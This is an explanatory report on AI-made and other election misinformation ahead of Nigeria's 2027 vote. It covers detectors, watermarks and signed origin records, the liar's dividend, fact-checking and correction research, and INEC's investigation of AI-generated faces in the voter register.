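Detectors infer how a file was made, while watermarks and signed origin records rely on information added when the file was created or published.

A watermark, such as Google's SynthID, is a pattern that an AI company builds into the pixels or sound its generator produces. People cannot see or hear the pattern, but the company's checking software can find it. Heavy editing or compression may weaken the signal, and a forger can avoid watermarks by using a generator that doesn't add them.

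A signed origin record is attached to a file and states where the file came from and how it was edited. Content Credentials, based on an industry standard called C2PA, is the best-known version. The camera or editing program computes a short code, called a hash, from the file's contents and signs the record with a secret digital key. Anyone can use the matching public key to check the signature. If someone later changes the file without making a new record, the file no longer matches the hash.

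| Method | What a positive result means | What a negative result means |
|---|---|---|
| Detector | The file resembles AI-made examples | The tool found no familiar traces, but it may have missed a fake |
| Watermark | That company's generator produced or altered at least part of the file | The file may come from another generator, or the signal may be lost |
| Signed origin record | The file has not changed since the named signer signed it | Very little, because apps and screenshots often remove the record |

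A valid record does not make a caption true. Someone could use a camera that signs its pictures to photograph a fake on a computer screen, and the signature would still be valid. A genuine signed video from 2022 would also mislead viewers if someone presented it as new.

A missing watermark or record means little for most clips on WhatsApp. Both methods are more useful to someone who expects a dispute. If a campaign publishes a full, signed recording of every rally, fact-checkers can compare any altered clip with the original, and the candidate will find it harder to disown a real remark.

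### Genuine recordings dismissed as fake

The Oshiomhole video seemed to show the senator, a former APC national chairman, massaging a woman's foot in a private jet. It spread shortly after he was criticised for saying food was becoming too cheap. His media office said AI had generated the video. Researchers use the term "liar's dividend" for the advantage a politician gains by dismissing genuine evidence as fake.

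Oshiomhole's side argued that the opening shot, of the woman on the aircraft steps, did not match the remaining 23 seconds, according to allAfrica. But a mismatch may only mean that someone joined two shots in ordinary editing, which is not evidence of AI.

Dubawa rated the senator's claim false, although some of its evidence was weak. One detector found no trace of AI, another was inconclusive, and a third could not analyse the video. Fact-checkers also pointed to the consistent lighting and the lack of blurred fingers, but good generators now often get such details right. The best evidence was the video's source, which Dubawa traced to the TikTok account of Leshaan Da Gama, a South African influencer. She wrote on Instagram that the video "wasn't AI", according to news outlets.

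Dubawa's conclusion that the video was "likely real" was more cautious than its headline. The Whistler's *Viral Oshiomhole Foot-Massage Video Not AI-Generated* also rejected the AI claim. The detector result alone could not have settled whether the video was real. With the illustrative error rates above, if a clip had a 50% chance of being genuine before the test, that chance would rise to about 82% after a detector failed to flag it.

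In November, Deutsche Welle reported another case, described by Akintunde Babatunde, who directs the Centre for Journalism Innovation and Development. A lawmaker made inflammatory remarks at a campaign rally and then said the clips were manipulated. The article does not name the lawmaker. The description does not fit Oshiomhole's video, which was filmed in a jet. It is closer to the Osun video of Senator Francis Fadahunsi, which people had wrongly called AI-generated, but not close enough to identify him as the lawmaker.

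More recently, on 28 November, Tinubu's political adviser, Ibrahim Kabir Masari, said that AI had fabricated viral videos of people chanting against the president, according to NigerianEye's *Masari Dismisses Anti-Tinubu Chants as AI-Generated, Defends Islamic Clerics* (2026). His statement is not proof that they were fake. A public crowd is easier to check than a private flight, because many people there will have had phones. If several of them posted the same chant from different angles on the same day, and the buildings and clothing match, fabrication is much less likely.

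*The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2024) tested whether such denials work, in five experiments with 15,287 American adults between February 2021 and November 2022. Each participant saw a real story, as text or video, about insensitive or embarrassing remarks by one of four politicians, two Democrats and two Republicans. The researchers chose politicians who were no longer active to avoid influencing a real election.

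In four of the experiments, the politician then either made no response or falsely claimed the story was misinformation. EGAP's *How politicians' claims of "fake news" undermine political accountability* describes two versions of this claim. In one, the politician said nobody could know what was true with so much misinformation around. In the other, the politician blamed political opponents and appealed to loyal supporters. Participants then said whether they would support, defend, vote for or donate to the politician.

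After a text story, the appeal to uncertainty raised support for the politician by 0.17 standard deviations across the four experiments, and the attack on opponents raised it by 0.21. In the first experiment, about 44% of those who saw no response said they would not support the politician, compared with between 32% and 34% of those who saw either claim. Supporters of the rival party also became less hostile.

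Video was much harder to dismiss. In the first experiment, neither claim significantly raised support. The researchers repeated that experiment exactly in November 2022 with 4,432 people. The appeal to uncertainty failed again, but blaming opponents now raised support by 0.14 standard deviations. Schiff and colleagues could not determine why. The repeat took place just after American elections, when party feeling may have been stronger, and the share of participants who had not heard of deepfakes had fallen from 22% to 8%.

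Their other repeat experiments, which used only text, again found that the claims raised support. It is less clear whether people believed the denials. In one experiment with a more precise question, 44% of those who saw no response believed that the politician had made the remark, compared with about 35% of those who saw either claim. Earlier experiments had found no clear effect on belief, so a politician may gain support simply by appearing to fight back.

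Another experiment compared the appeal to uncertainty with an apology and a plain denial. The appeal produced 0.10 standard deviations more support than the apology, but its advantage over the plain denial was small enough to be due to chance. Mentioning misinformation may therefore add little to a false denial.

These results are only a rough guide to Nigeria in 2027. The participants were Americans reading about politicians who had left office, and the last experiment took place before realistic AI video became common. Nigerians who have since seen convincing fakes may be more willing to believe that a genuine video is fake. The researchers also did not test audio-only recordings. A voice note is easier to fake than a video of a public rally, and a listener has less to check, so a politician might find it easier to disown.

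In a separate experiment, the researchers found that fact-checking can eliminate the politician's gain, so fact-checkers have good reason to publish their findings when a disputed recording turns out to be real.

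## Deciding which falsehoods to answer, and correcting them

On the eve of the Ekiti governorship election in June 2026, a post on X said that violence in the Isan/Oye area had left one person dead and a police station on fire. Fact-checkers traced the unrest to a dispute after a football match, according to DAIDAC's *Is EkitiDecides a Mirror of 2027 General Elections?* (2026). DAIDAC is the part of the Centre for Journalism Innovation and Development (CJID) that monitors online falsehoods.

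INEC and newsrooms must decide whether to answer each such post. A public answer may stop a rumour before it keeps voters at home, but it may also spread the rumour to people who would otherwise never have heard it.

### Choosing what to answer

*Can corrections spread misinformation to new audiences?* (Ecker, Lewandowsky and Chadwick, 2020) tested one argument for silence, that repeating a false claim, even to deny it, makes more people believe it. In its three experiments, with 1,718 participants, people who read corrections of false claims that were new to them did not, overall, believe those claims more strongly a week later than people who had seen neither the claims nor the corrections.

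A correction is therefore unlikely to make many of its readers believe the falsehood. But people on phones may see only the headline or a cropped screenshot of the fake, so both should include the word "false". The better reason to leave some falsehoods unanswered is the time it takes to check them. The Nigerian Fact-checkers' Coalition listed 13 checks on Osun's election day, some of which required calls to police, electoral officials and residents.

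Before the Osun governorship election, the coalition said it was most concerned about falsehoods that could fuel violence, discourage voting or undermine confidence in the election, according to RoundCheck's *NFC opens situation rooms, warns of misinformation ahead of Osun governorship election* (2026). When deciding which falsehoods to answer, an editor could consider those risks along with each claim's timing, how fast it is spreading and how many people it has reached. The answers below are working rules, and their thresholds have not been tested.

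| Question | Answer publicly if | Wait or reply privately if |
|---|---|---|
| Could people get hurt or stay at home? | The post names a place or group in danger | It is an insult or an obvious joke |
| How close is the vote? | People could act on it before the next bulletin | There are weeks left to gather evidence |
| How fast is it spreading? | Fresh copies keep appearing on several platforms | The number of shares has barely moved |
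| How many people have seen it? | Unconnected people are asking about it | Only the author's followers have reacted |

Harm comes first because a correction that arrives after the polls close can't help a voter who stayed at home. During the Osun campaign, police had to correct false reports of bandit invasions in Inisa and Oyan, according to Dubawa. In a CJID survey of 4,169 young people in Osun and Ekiti, 42.3% named violence or intimidation as a barrier to taking part in politics. The survey doesn't show how many would stay at home because of one false report, but it gives fact-checkers reason to answer false reports of violence even when few people have shared them.

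How fast a message is spreading can matter more than how many people have already seen it. On Osun's election day, a WhatsApp message offered 100,000 naira from the singer Davido and told readers to forward a link to five groups or 15 people. Suppose one recipient in ten forwards it to 15 others. Each round then reaches one and a half times as many people as the last, so if 100 people receive it at first, the tenth round of forwarding reaches about 5,800. If only one in 20 forwards it, the message dies out. These rates are invented, but they show why an editor should compare two counts taken an hour apart.

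Reach is hard to measure on WhatsApp, which has no public view counts. The coalition invited readers of ICIR's *LIVE-CHECK* (2025) to send in claims through the app, and the number of unconnected people who send the same message gives a rough indication of how far it has spread. View counts on other platforms are imperfect too, because one person can account for several views and a view doesn't show that anyone believed the post.

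By these tests, the coalition could have ignored the pictures of Donald Trump observing the Osun election. A newsroom that decides to wait should still save the post, draft an answer and set a time to check it again. If a reader has asked about the post, the newsroom can reply privately with little effort.

INEC is the natural body to answer claims about dates, procedures and declarations of results. International IDEA's *Information and Electoral Integrity* (2025), written for West African electoral commissions, says they are responsible for the integrity of information as well as of elections. But a commission may look partisan if it rules on what one candidate said about another, so fact-checkers should handle those claims.

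### How much election falsehood is AI-made

By a rough count, the coalition's lists for the Anambra and Osun elections contain 46 different checks, 33 of which concern false, misleading or unsupported claims. A few entries have no verdict, so the table classes them by their findings.

| Technique | Anambra 2025 | Osun 2026 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A claim in words or figures | 13 | 6 | 19 |
| Real footage or a photograph from another time or place | 5 | 4 | 9 |
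| Real and apparently current material with a false description | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| An AI-made or digitally altered picture | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| All false, misleading or unsupported claims | 19 | 14 | 33 |

The only possible AI case is the set of Trump pictures in Ogundapo's election-day list, and someone may have edited those without AI. Recycled images were far more common. In Anambra, Dubawa's *LIVE FACT-CHECKS* (2025) traced a photograph of a man with a head wound to a party clash in 2018, and a video of women getting help to thumbprint ballots to 2023. Dubawa also found that a bag of cash the ADC coalition posted as evidence of collusion came from a 2019 seizure in Benue State.

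The claims made in words were often minor. Dubawa's *PRE-ELECTION FACT CHECKS* (2025) covered an incorrect number of polling units and a claim that voters must use their index finger. Before the Osun vote, Ogundapo documented a disputed Accord politician's announcement that the party had endorsed its rival.

One case in 33 is 3%, but with so small a sample the true share could be as high as about 16%, even if the coalition had drawn its claims at random. In fact it chose claims that were important and that its staff could check, and it sees little of what people send privately. The lists also concentrate on the days around voting, when people argue about violence, cash and results.

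AI-made misinformation may be more common during the campaign. In January Bukola Idowu, who leads the Kimpact Development Initiative, said AI had driven a significant portion of the misinformation recorded in December, according to First Daily's *Misinformation Threatens Osun Elections, KDI Urges Voter Vigilance* (2026). Lois Ugbede of Dubawa told Deutsche Welle in November that AI-driven disinformation was "becoming commonplace", as allAfrica reported. Both work close to the problem, but "significant" and "commonplace" are too vague to compare with a count. CDD Fact Check's *Osun 2026* (2026) found no AI in the five false campaign claims it identified, three of which were politicians' statements about the state's record.

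Some AI fakes have reached large audiences. Dubawa described an image of Peter Obi having tea with the late military ruler Sani Abacha, which drew about 134,000 views on X in eight days in July 2025. A fake Trump announcement about immigration from Nigeria drew 871,000 views.

Retelling can also make AI's share of misinformation look larger. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Q&A* (2024) says that deepfakes filled social media before Nigeria's 2023 vote, "as well as paid posts falsely linking candidates to militant or separatist groups". In Deutsche Welle's version, the deepfakes themselves linked candidates to terrorism. Dubawa calls the 2023 recording of Atiku Abubakar a deepfake but says analysts found that somebody had pieced it together from earlier speeches, which ordinary audio editing can do.

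### Coordinated and foreign campaigns

Counting claims also doesn't measure the effort behind them, some of which comes from Nigeria's parties. *Political Campaign Responses to Information Disorder* (Ibrahim and Ekdale, 2025), a study of press statements from the three leading presidential campaigns of 2023, reports that the campaigns' media units answered attacks but also produced falsehoods about rivals and reinforced others already in circulation. A correction from a party may be accurate, but an editor should check it as carefully as the original claim.

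Dubawa's *Sowing discord* examined an X account that gave its location as Mali and had 26,100 followers. It had posted more than 100,000 times since January 2023, and about 83% of its content concerned Russia. One post used a 2013 photograph to illustrate an attack in Abia State that never happened, and received 13,900 views. A deepfake of the businessman Aliko Dangote speaking French received more than 80,000 views. The account became more active during Nigeria's protests of August 2024, when some demonstrators waved Russian flags.

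Dubawa also found accounts that often reposted this material, and called them coordinated. Frequent reposting is weak evidence of coordination, because people who share an opinion also repost each other. One of the accounts belonged to a self-described Nigerian admirer of Russia, who may have believed what he wrote. Payment records would be better evidence of coordination.

Other investigators describe a larger operation. Viginum, the French agency that tracks foreign information manipulation, worked with British and EU officials on a report that puts Nigeria at the centre of a covert Russian campaign using AI, according to Ojeme's *Nigeria targeted in digital Russian influence campaign, says French intelligence report*. France competes with Russia for influence in the region, which is a reason to check the evidence for each account rather than rely on the headline. For *Mapping Digital Influence,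 Political Legitimacy, and Geopolitical Realignment in West Africa*, CDD-West Africa monitored 30,558 online publications between July and September 2025 and found coordinated narratives about the region's military governments. That total covers all the material monitored, so it is not a count of falsehoods.

Influence efforts can use methods other than fake accounts. HumAngle's *Nigeria Is Facing An Information War In Its Own Language* describes efforts linked to Niger that included a tour of newsrooms in northern Nigeria.

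Many Nigerians suspect foreign influence from countries other than Russia. TechCabal's *Nigeria heads into 2027 election worried about AI, report warns it's unprepared* describes a survey of 829 people in eight states in April and May 2026. When asked about foreign influence, 35.7% named the United States, 11% China and 7.5% the United Kingdom, according to SBM Intelligence's *The Algorithm and the Ballot Box*. The survey doesn't measure actual foreign influence, but a correction that simply blames Russia may not persuade people who distrust the United States more.

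When a falsehood seems to come from a network of accounts, fact-checkers should correct the claim first and publish the evidence about the accounts separately. The correction can go out within the hour, but proving who runs the accounts may take months.

### Elections in other countries

*We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024), the best-known attempt to measure AI's role in elections, reviewed the cases that the magazine WIRED had collected from that year's elections around the world. In half of them, nobody intended to deceive. Some campaigns used AI to translate a candidate's words or to make an avatar. Most of the deceptive half would have been cheap to reproduce without AI. However, the review covered only cases that journalists had noticed, and it is now dated because the tools have improved greatly since.

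Moldova is a good test of what happens when the supply of AI-made misinformation grows. Before the country's parliamentary election in September 2025, Biro's *TikTok AI bots are amplifying Russian disinformation ahead of Moldova's elections* identified more than 100 TikTok accounts and about 2,000 videos, and found dozens of accounts that posted almost nothing but AI-made clips. Undercover reporters also joined a network that recruited people to spread falsehoods, and the BBC identified 90 linked accounts, according to DFRLab's *Paid to post* (2025). The governing party, a main target, kept its majority. DFRLab's *TikTok accounts use AI-generated videos to incite anti-government protests in Moldova* (2026) reported that at least 25 TikTok accounts used AI videos the following March to call people to protests that never took place.

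Those outcomes don't prove that the videos had no effect. Nobody knows how Moldovans would have voted without them, and police were watching the protest campaign. Similarly, a fake recording of a candidate plotting electoral fraud spread in Slovakia two days before the 2023 vote and the candidate lost, but that doesn't prove the recording caused the loss.

A case in Ireland is a closer parallel to a false declaration of Nigeria's election result. Days before the Irish presidential election in October 2025, an AI-made news bulletin showed the candidate Catherine Connolly withdrawing. She denied it, voters could see her still campaigning, and she won easily. A false result in Nigeria would be harder to disprove, because nobody can produce a final total while officials are still adding up votes.

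The African evidence again includes many simple forgeries. In 2026 Africa Check exposed a fake Kikuyu-language headline from a Kenyan newspaper saying President William Ruto had lost a by-election. *Testing the fault lines* analysed samples of fake content from elections in South Africa, Kenya, Nigeria and Senegal and held focus groups with media students. Students with more media training were more careful about what they shared, though people who choose to study the media may be more careful to begin with.

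### Effects on belief, votes and trust

A person can believe a false story without changing their vote, or reject it but trust the news less afterwards, so researchers measure belief, voting and trust separately.

Porter and Wood's *The global effectiveness of fact-checking* (2021) has the most relevant evidence for Nigeria on how fact-checks affect belief. They ran experiments at the same time in Nigeria, Argentina, South Africa and the United Kingdom. They randomly assigned people to see a false claim, a false claim followed by a fact-check, or neither, then asked how much they believed the claim on a five-point scale. Seeing the false claim raised belief by less than 0.07 points. Adding the fact-check lowered it by at least 0.59 points.

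Corrections are less likely to change how people vote than what they believe. In *Facts, alternative facts, and fact checking in times of post-truth politics*, Barrera, Guriev and colleagues (2020) showed 2,480 French people misleading statements by the presidential candidate Marine Le Pen. The statements were persuasive, and adding the correct facts improved people's knowledge but did not reduce their support for her. A Nigerian fact-checker should therefore judge a correction by whether people know the truth, not by whether a candidate loses votes.

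Deepfakes may be more likely to weaken people's trust in news than to deceive them. Vaccari and Chadwick (2020), in *Deepfakes and Disinformation*, showed British participants a fake video of Barack Obama. More of them were left uncertain than were deceived, and those who were uncertain tended to have less trust in news on social media. Deepfakes are better now, so they may deceive a larger share of people.

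None of these studies covers a tense evening outside a collation centre. The average effect across thousands of survey participants may be close to zero, but the effect on a few hundred angry people could still be serious, and that is enough people for a riot.

### AI-written and targeted messages

AI can also persuade without faking anything. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) had chatbots argue for a candidate in text conversations with voters. In the United States, a bot supporting Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale. The effects on opposition voters in Canada and Poland were about 10 points.

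In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) studied what makes AI models persuasive, testing 19 models on 707 political issues with 76,977 participants in Britain. Extra training for persuasion made models up to 51% more persuasive, and better instructions up to 27%. Tailoring the argument to the individual added much less. The methods that made a model more persuasive also made it less accurate, because it made more factual claims and got more of them wrong.

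Amupitan warned about microtargeting, which Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) tested in *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* by giving 8,587 people AI-written messages. The messages changed minds, but those tailored to the reader were not significantly more persuasive than general ones. The experiment did not test contradictory promises to different communities.

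These results apply only partly to Nigeria. The participants agreed to read or talk at length, while a Nigerian voter can ignore a forwarded message or may lack the mobile data for a long chat. Ethnicity, religion and party networks may also limit how much arguments can sway voters. But today's models are stronger than those in the trials, and many Nigerians now use chatbots by choice. The easiest use in January will probably be to write hundreds of differently worded versions of one message, which would make a coordinated campaign harder to recognise.

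### What makes a correction work

Porter and Wood tested 22 fact-checks, and most of the effects were still visible more than two weeks later, so a correction seen on New Year's Day could still have an effect on 16 January. But they made sure that people saw the corrections, which no newsroom can do. On their average figures, a correction would have to reach about 12% of the people who saw a falsehood to cancel the belief the falsehood added (0.07 ÷ 0.59). This is a rough guide, because the people who most need a correction may be the least likely to see it.

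**Wording.** A correction of a false declaration might read: "INEC has not declared a winner in this state. At 8:15 p.m. officials were still adding up votes, and 640 polling units had no form on IReV. A graphic saying that a candidate has won is false." It begins with the fact, gives the time and evidence, and mentions the falsehood once. But editors should not spend long on the order, because Swire-Thompson, Cook and colleagues (2021) compared several layouts in *Correction format has a limited role when debunking misinformation* and found that offering any correction mattered more than its format.

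A verdict should not claim more than the evidence supports. Ogundapo recorded that in Osun the coalition marked as incorrect a claim that thugs had carried off election materials in Ada, because INEC's state commissioner and a police commissioner had received no report of it. But the officials may not have heard yet. "No confirmation by noon" would have been accurate, and would have stayed accurate even if a report had come in at one o'clock.

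Contact details need checking too. During the Ekiti election, the police published a toll-free number, 080062335577, but callers found that it did not exist. The working line had one zero fewer, according to DAIDAC. Before a number goes into a correction, someone should call it from each major network.

**Timing.** A late correction still helps people judge what is true. In *Timing matters when correcting fake news* (2021), Brashier, Pennycook and colleagues showed "true" or "false" tags before, during or after headlines and tested 2,683 people a week later. Tags shown afterwards cut mistaken judgements by 25.3%, compared with 8.6% for those shown alongside and 5.7% for those shown beforehand. But a voter deciding whether it is safe to go out can't wait, so on election day a short holding statement should come first and the full explanation later.

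Preparation makes that speed possible. Before the 2023 election, the FactCheckHub tracked politicians' statements for over a year, then joined the coalition in checking claims live during debates, according to the Reuters Institute. The coalition also publishes explainers about voting and results, as Ogundapo noted. Fact-checkers can write most of these before the matching falsehoods spread.

A rumour in Hausa needs an answer in Hausa, written by someone who knows how the claim sounds to local people. Every translation must keep "leading" distinct from "declared elected". Radio can carry the answer to people without a smartphone or mobile data. A presenter should state the true position first and repeat it at the end, because some listeners will tune in halfway through. Playing the fake clip adds nothing and lets someone record it from the station's broadcast.

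According to Dubawa, about 95% of Nigerians who are online use WhatsApp. Corrections sent through the app have worked elsewhere in Africa. *Countering misinformation via WhatsApp* (Bowles, Larreguy and Liu, 2020) tested messages about COVID-19 that a Zimbabwean organisation sent to its 27,000 subscribers at randomly chosen times. Knowledge rose by 0.26 standard deviations among the 864 people who answered a survey. The subscribers already trusted the sender, so INEC should not expect the same result among people who do not trust it.

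Bowles, Croke and colleagues (2025) sent people in South Africa fact-checks every two weeks for six months. *Sustaining Exposure to Fact-Checks* reports that recipients became better at recognising new falsehoods, especially if they got short texts rather than podcasts. But Pasquetto, Jahani and colleagues (2022) found in *Social Debunking of Misinformation on WhatsApp* that audio corrected beliefs better than text or pictures in India and Pakistan. Podcasts take more patience than voice notes, which may explain the difference. A newsroom can send a two-sentence text with a 20-second recording and ask readers to forward both to the group where they saw the claim.

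Labels alone may do little. *Battling the coronavirus 'infodemic' among social media users in Kenya and Nigeria* (Offer-Westort, Rosenzweig and Athey, 2024) reports an experiment conducted through Facebook Messenger with 7,794 Nigerians and 7,498 Kenyans. Warning flags and links to related articles had almost no effect on whether people intended to share false posts. Asking people to think about accuracy reduced their intention to share false posts by 2.3 percentage points, or about 5%. The posts were about health, and people who intend to share a post may not actually do so.

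### Warnings issued before the vote

INEC can answer some falsehoods before they appear, a method researchers call prebunking. It already knows that some forms will reach IReV late, somebody will announce a winner too early, and a BVAS somewhere will fail.

In *Prebunking and credible source corrections increase election credibility*, Carey, Fogarty and colleagues (2025) found that giving people in the United States and Brazil factual information about how officials protect elections raised their confidence in the results. The facts seemed to matter more than any warning that false claims were coming. Corrections also worked when they came from people speaking against their own political interest. The Nigerian equivalent would be a losing party's agent who confirms that the official figure matches the party's own copy.

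A vague warning such as "Beware of deepfakes" gives voters nothing to check and may help a politician disown a real recording. In *Prominent misinformation interventions reduce misperceptions but increase scepticism*, Hoes, Aitken and colleagues (2024) tested fact-checks and media literacy advice on 6,127 people in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong. These measures reduced belief in false information but also made people more doubtful of true information.

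A better message from INEC would be: "Some result forms will appear late because of poor network coverage. Officials will still take the paper forms to the collation centre. Only the returning officer can declare a winner." Brashier and colleagues found that the effect of tags shown in advance faded fastest, so INEC should repeat the message on election night and add the number of forms still missing.

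### Is the fear of AI overstated?

In *Don't Panic (Yet)*, Simon and Altay (2025) argue that it is. They say people already had more falsehoods than they could read, and most ignore political material that doesn't suit them. A better fake adds little because demand limits its effect more than supply does. The coalition's counts fit that argument. Anyone who wanted to show money changing hands in Anambra could use an old photograph, and an AI-made one would have persuaded much the same people.

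The counterargument is that Nigeria is more exposed than the countries where most of the research took place. EUISS (2025), a brief from the European Union's foreign policy institute, rates it among the West African countries more vulnerable to foreign manipulation. Slow election results add to the risk, as does distrust of INEC. In CJID's survey, 40.4% of the young respondents did not trust INEC to run a free and fair election, while 35.5% did. When a video from Ekiti claimed that people would vote without BVAS checks, people blamed INEC in most of the reactions DAIDAC observed, without asking whether the video was authentic.

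Trust in INEC is low, but 68% of Nigerians trusted the news in the Reuters Institute's 2026 survey, against a global average of 37%, according to *The newsrooms winning the world's trust are now African* (Imoh, 2026). The institute surveys people who are online, so the figure may not hold in villages with no signal. Still, it suggests that a correction will spread further if a radio station or newspaper has checked it independently than if the outlet only repeats INEC's statement.

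The two arguments are partly about different dangers. There is little evidence that AI fakes will change many Nigerians' choice of president. A false declaration of the result in the hours before the real one is a more serious threat, because it can do harm just by bringing people onto the streets. A cloned voice could make it more convincing than a typed total. The fake would have far less time to mislead people if most result forms were already on IReV, and INEC has more control over uploading those forms than over anyone's use of AI.

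## Protecting INEC's own records and accounts

When INEC denies a false result, people will believe it only if they trust the records it cites and recognise the account that posts the denial. Both came under suspicion in 2026. In April, screenshots seemed to show its chairman taking political sides. In June, somebody used a staff login to leak a candidate's registration details. In October, Nigerians found what looked like invented people in the voter register.

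### How AI-made faces reached the voter register

INEC registered new voters in three phases between 25 August 2025 and 26 July 2026. From 9 to 15 October it displayed a preliminary register in the wards so people could object to entries and report mistakes. On 26 October it put the same register online.

Screenshots of odd-looking voter photographs soon spread on social media. *Voters’ register scandal* (Salaudeen, 2026) traces some of the records to Etsako West and Esan Central in Edo State. People also complained of dead voters on the register, missing names, and duplicate records that shared one national identity number, according to *INEC Probes Alleged AI Photos, Duplicate Voter Records In Register* (Ukanwa, 2026).

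INEC announced an investigation on 27 October, as Suleiman (2026) reported in *INEC speaks on suspicious photos in voter register*. It said it had already flagged some questionable records during the ward display, and that the online copy did not reflect all the corrections under way. This was a poor defence, because people reading the register online could not tell which entries INEC already doubted.

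Lawrence Bayode, INEC's technology director, gave a fuller explanation on 30 October. Agbo (2026), in *INEC ICT director reveals how AI-generated photos entered voter register*, quotes him as saying that some registration officers had used their logins to add irregular records. He said some of the pictures were AI-generated and others were just "very bad registration". He said he knew what the officers had done and how, "but honestly, I don't know why".

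Most accusations of AI use in Nigeria are not confirmed by the accused. INEC confirmed this one, but it has not said how many of the faces were AI-made.

On 9 November Amupitan said INEC had identified 54 people in 10 states who had allegedly broken the registration rules. Two days later Mohammed Kudu Haruna, an INEC national commissioner, said the commission had taken the AI-generated photographs down. By 1 December INEC had sent the suspects' details to law enforcement agencies, allAfrica reported. Nineteen of the suspects were permanent employees and 35 temporary staff. INEC is due to publish the final certified register on 15 December.

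### How ABIS flags a record

INEC screens registrations with its Automated Biometric Identification System (ABIS), which looks for people who appear more than once. Such a system converts each person's fingerprints and face into a set of measurements, compares them with everyone else's, and gives each pair of records a similarity score. It flags pairs that score above a threshold, and staff then decide whether both records belong to the same person, a review INEC calls adjudication.

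INEC's *National Publication of Register of Voters* (2019) gives the threshold for an earlier system as a score of 200. This score is on that software's own scale and is not a percentage. INEC later added face recognition to the fingerprint check, according to Prime Business Africa's *INEC Distributes Materials In Osun For Saturday Polls*.

Staff have to review the flags because the number of comparisons is enormous. Checking 11 million new records against more than 90 million old ones means about 1,000 trillion pairs. If the software wrongly matched just one pair in a billion, it would produce about a million false matches. (The error rate is invented, and comparing several fingers as well as a face reduces mistakes.)

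When ABIS finds a genuine duplicate, the first registration stays valid and the second is void, according to INEC's *2023*, a news item from before that year's elections. A registration with incomplete data also fails. Under the 2019 rule, INEC instead kept the record that had fingerprints, or else the latest one.

The current rule explains many of the complaints about missing names. Amupitan said most came from people who had moved and registered again instead of asking for a transfer. ABIS voided the second registration, so their names are still on the list at their old address. They can still vote there, but someone who has moved from Kano to Lagos may find that impossible.

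An invented person is harder for ABIS to catch than a duplicate. Special registration exists for people with no fingers or incomplete ones, and Bayode said some people had exploited it to create questionable profiles with official credentials. Without fingerprints, the system can compare only the face and the written details. An image generator can supply a new face for every record, so the face check may find no match.

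In 2019, for people without fingerprints, INEC fell back on looking for records with the same full name, date of birth, polling unit, gender and special status. A dishonest officer could avoid an exact match by changing one letter of the name. The current system may be stricter, and Bayode said it detected the misuse of special registration. It is most likely to catch an officer who reuses a face or puts the same fingerprints on several records.

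### Why INEC keeps photographs that a phone has enhanced

Bayode said INEC would remove only photographs confirmed to be AI-generated, and would keep those that a phone's AI had improved. Many phones smooth skin, sharpen eyes and brighten faces automatically, so a voter may not know that AI has changed the picture. The picture still shows a real person, and deleting the record would take away that person's vote.

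A detector could flag both kinds of photograph, but it can't show whether a voter exists. INEC can check that better by asking the person to come to one of its offices with proof of identity, then taking a new picture there.

Retaking photos would also help some genuine voters, because the BVAS may fail to match a voter's face to a heavily enhanced picture on election day. Voters without usable fingerprints depend entirely on the face match. They also have the most to lose if INEC deletes special registrations carelessly, although they were not to blame for officials' misuse of the system.

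Haruna said INEC might struggle to stop people from altering their own photographs before uploading them. Having an officer take every final picture in person would largely solve that problem, but it would not protect against a dishonest officer.

### Why 268 flagged records probably means 268,000

*INEC flags 268 voter records over suspected AI-generated photos* (Innocent, 2026) reported on 2 November that ABIS had identified 268 suspect records, which would be one in 384,000 on a register of about 103 million. The article quotes Bayode as saying "268 records", but he or the transcript probably left out the word "thousand".

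On the same day, *INEC investigates officials over fake voter registrations* (Bakare, 2026) reported Bayode's statement that ABIS had flagged about 1.5 million of the new registrations. A week later Amupitan gave exact figures, reported in ThisDay's *INEC Removes 1.6m Invalid Registrations From Voters Register* (2026). By those figures, ABIS had flagged exactly 268,000 more records than INEC had rejected before the display.

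| New registrations, 2025–26 | Records |
|---|---|
| Collected | 11,088,238 |
| Flagged by ABIS | 1,545,052 |
| Rejected before the October display | 1,277,052 |
| Flagged, but reviewed only after the display | 268,000 |
| – later rejected | 217,722 |
| – later cleared | 50,278 |
| Found invalid by further screening | 113,886 |
| Rejected in total | 1,608,660 |

The 268,000 records make up 2.4% of the new registrations and about 0.26% of the register. Bayode described them as flagged for AI "or even something of irregularities", and INEC's totals do not show how many have AI-generated faces and how many are duplicates or have other faults.

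The number of flagged records also differs from the number of invalid ones. INEC cleared almost one in five of the 268,000, so deleting them all would have removed more than 50,000 people it now considers genuine. Further screening then found 113,886 invalid records that do not seem to have been among the original flags. If so, ABIS initially missed about 7% of the invalid registrations now known, and the number still undetected is unknown.

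The headlines about 1.6 million deletions also need correcting, because INEC had excluded about four-fifths of those records before it displayed the register. The other 331,608 made up 3.4% of the new registrations on display. ThisDay also gives INEC's combined total, including 873 dead voters, as 1,609,553, but its two components add up to 1,609,533. The error is trivial, but it appeared when INEC was trying to restore confidence in its counting.

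Most of the invalid registrations probably had nothing to do with AI. INEC rejected 14.5% of new registrations in 2025–26. It had rejected 22.6% in 2022, according to TheCable's *INEC identifies 23 officials involved in fake voter registration*, and 16.5% in Anambra in July 2025, based on the figures in INEC's *2.8 Million Voters Cleared for Anambra Governorship Election* (2025). The 54 suspects would have had to add more than 6,000 records each to create all 331,608 invalid records on display, so ordinary double registration is a likelier explanation for most of them.

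### The critics' case and INEC's reply

Oby Ezekwesili, a former education minister, wrote in an open memorandum of 3 November that INEC could not investigate itself. She proposed a "Citizens' Electoral Rescue Team" to clean up the register, according to Diokpa (2026), in *Ezekwesili Demands Independent Probe Of Voter Register Allegations*. On 16 November she said on television that the questionable entries, regardless of their number, had compromised the foundation of the election, allAfrica reported. She wanted the National Assembly to step in.

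Salaudeen writes that critics were also asking who stood to gain from the invented voters, why INEC did not remove them before it published the register, and what would protect genuine voters during the clean-up.

INEC displayed 268,000 records that ABIS had already flagged, before it had finished reviewing them. It may have run out of time or wanted to avoid removing real people too early. Either way, it could have marked these entries "under review", which would have made the October screenshots much less damaging.

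INEC's main reply was that the register was preliminary and that it had displayed it to find mistakes. This is fair, because public objections did lead to corrections, and a commission that hid its draft would have been harder to trust. But a record that an official invented is different from an ordinary mistake, such as a misspelt name.

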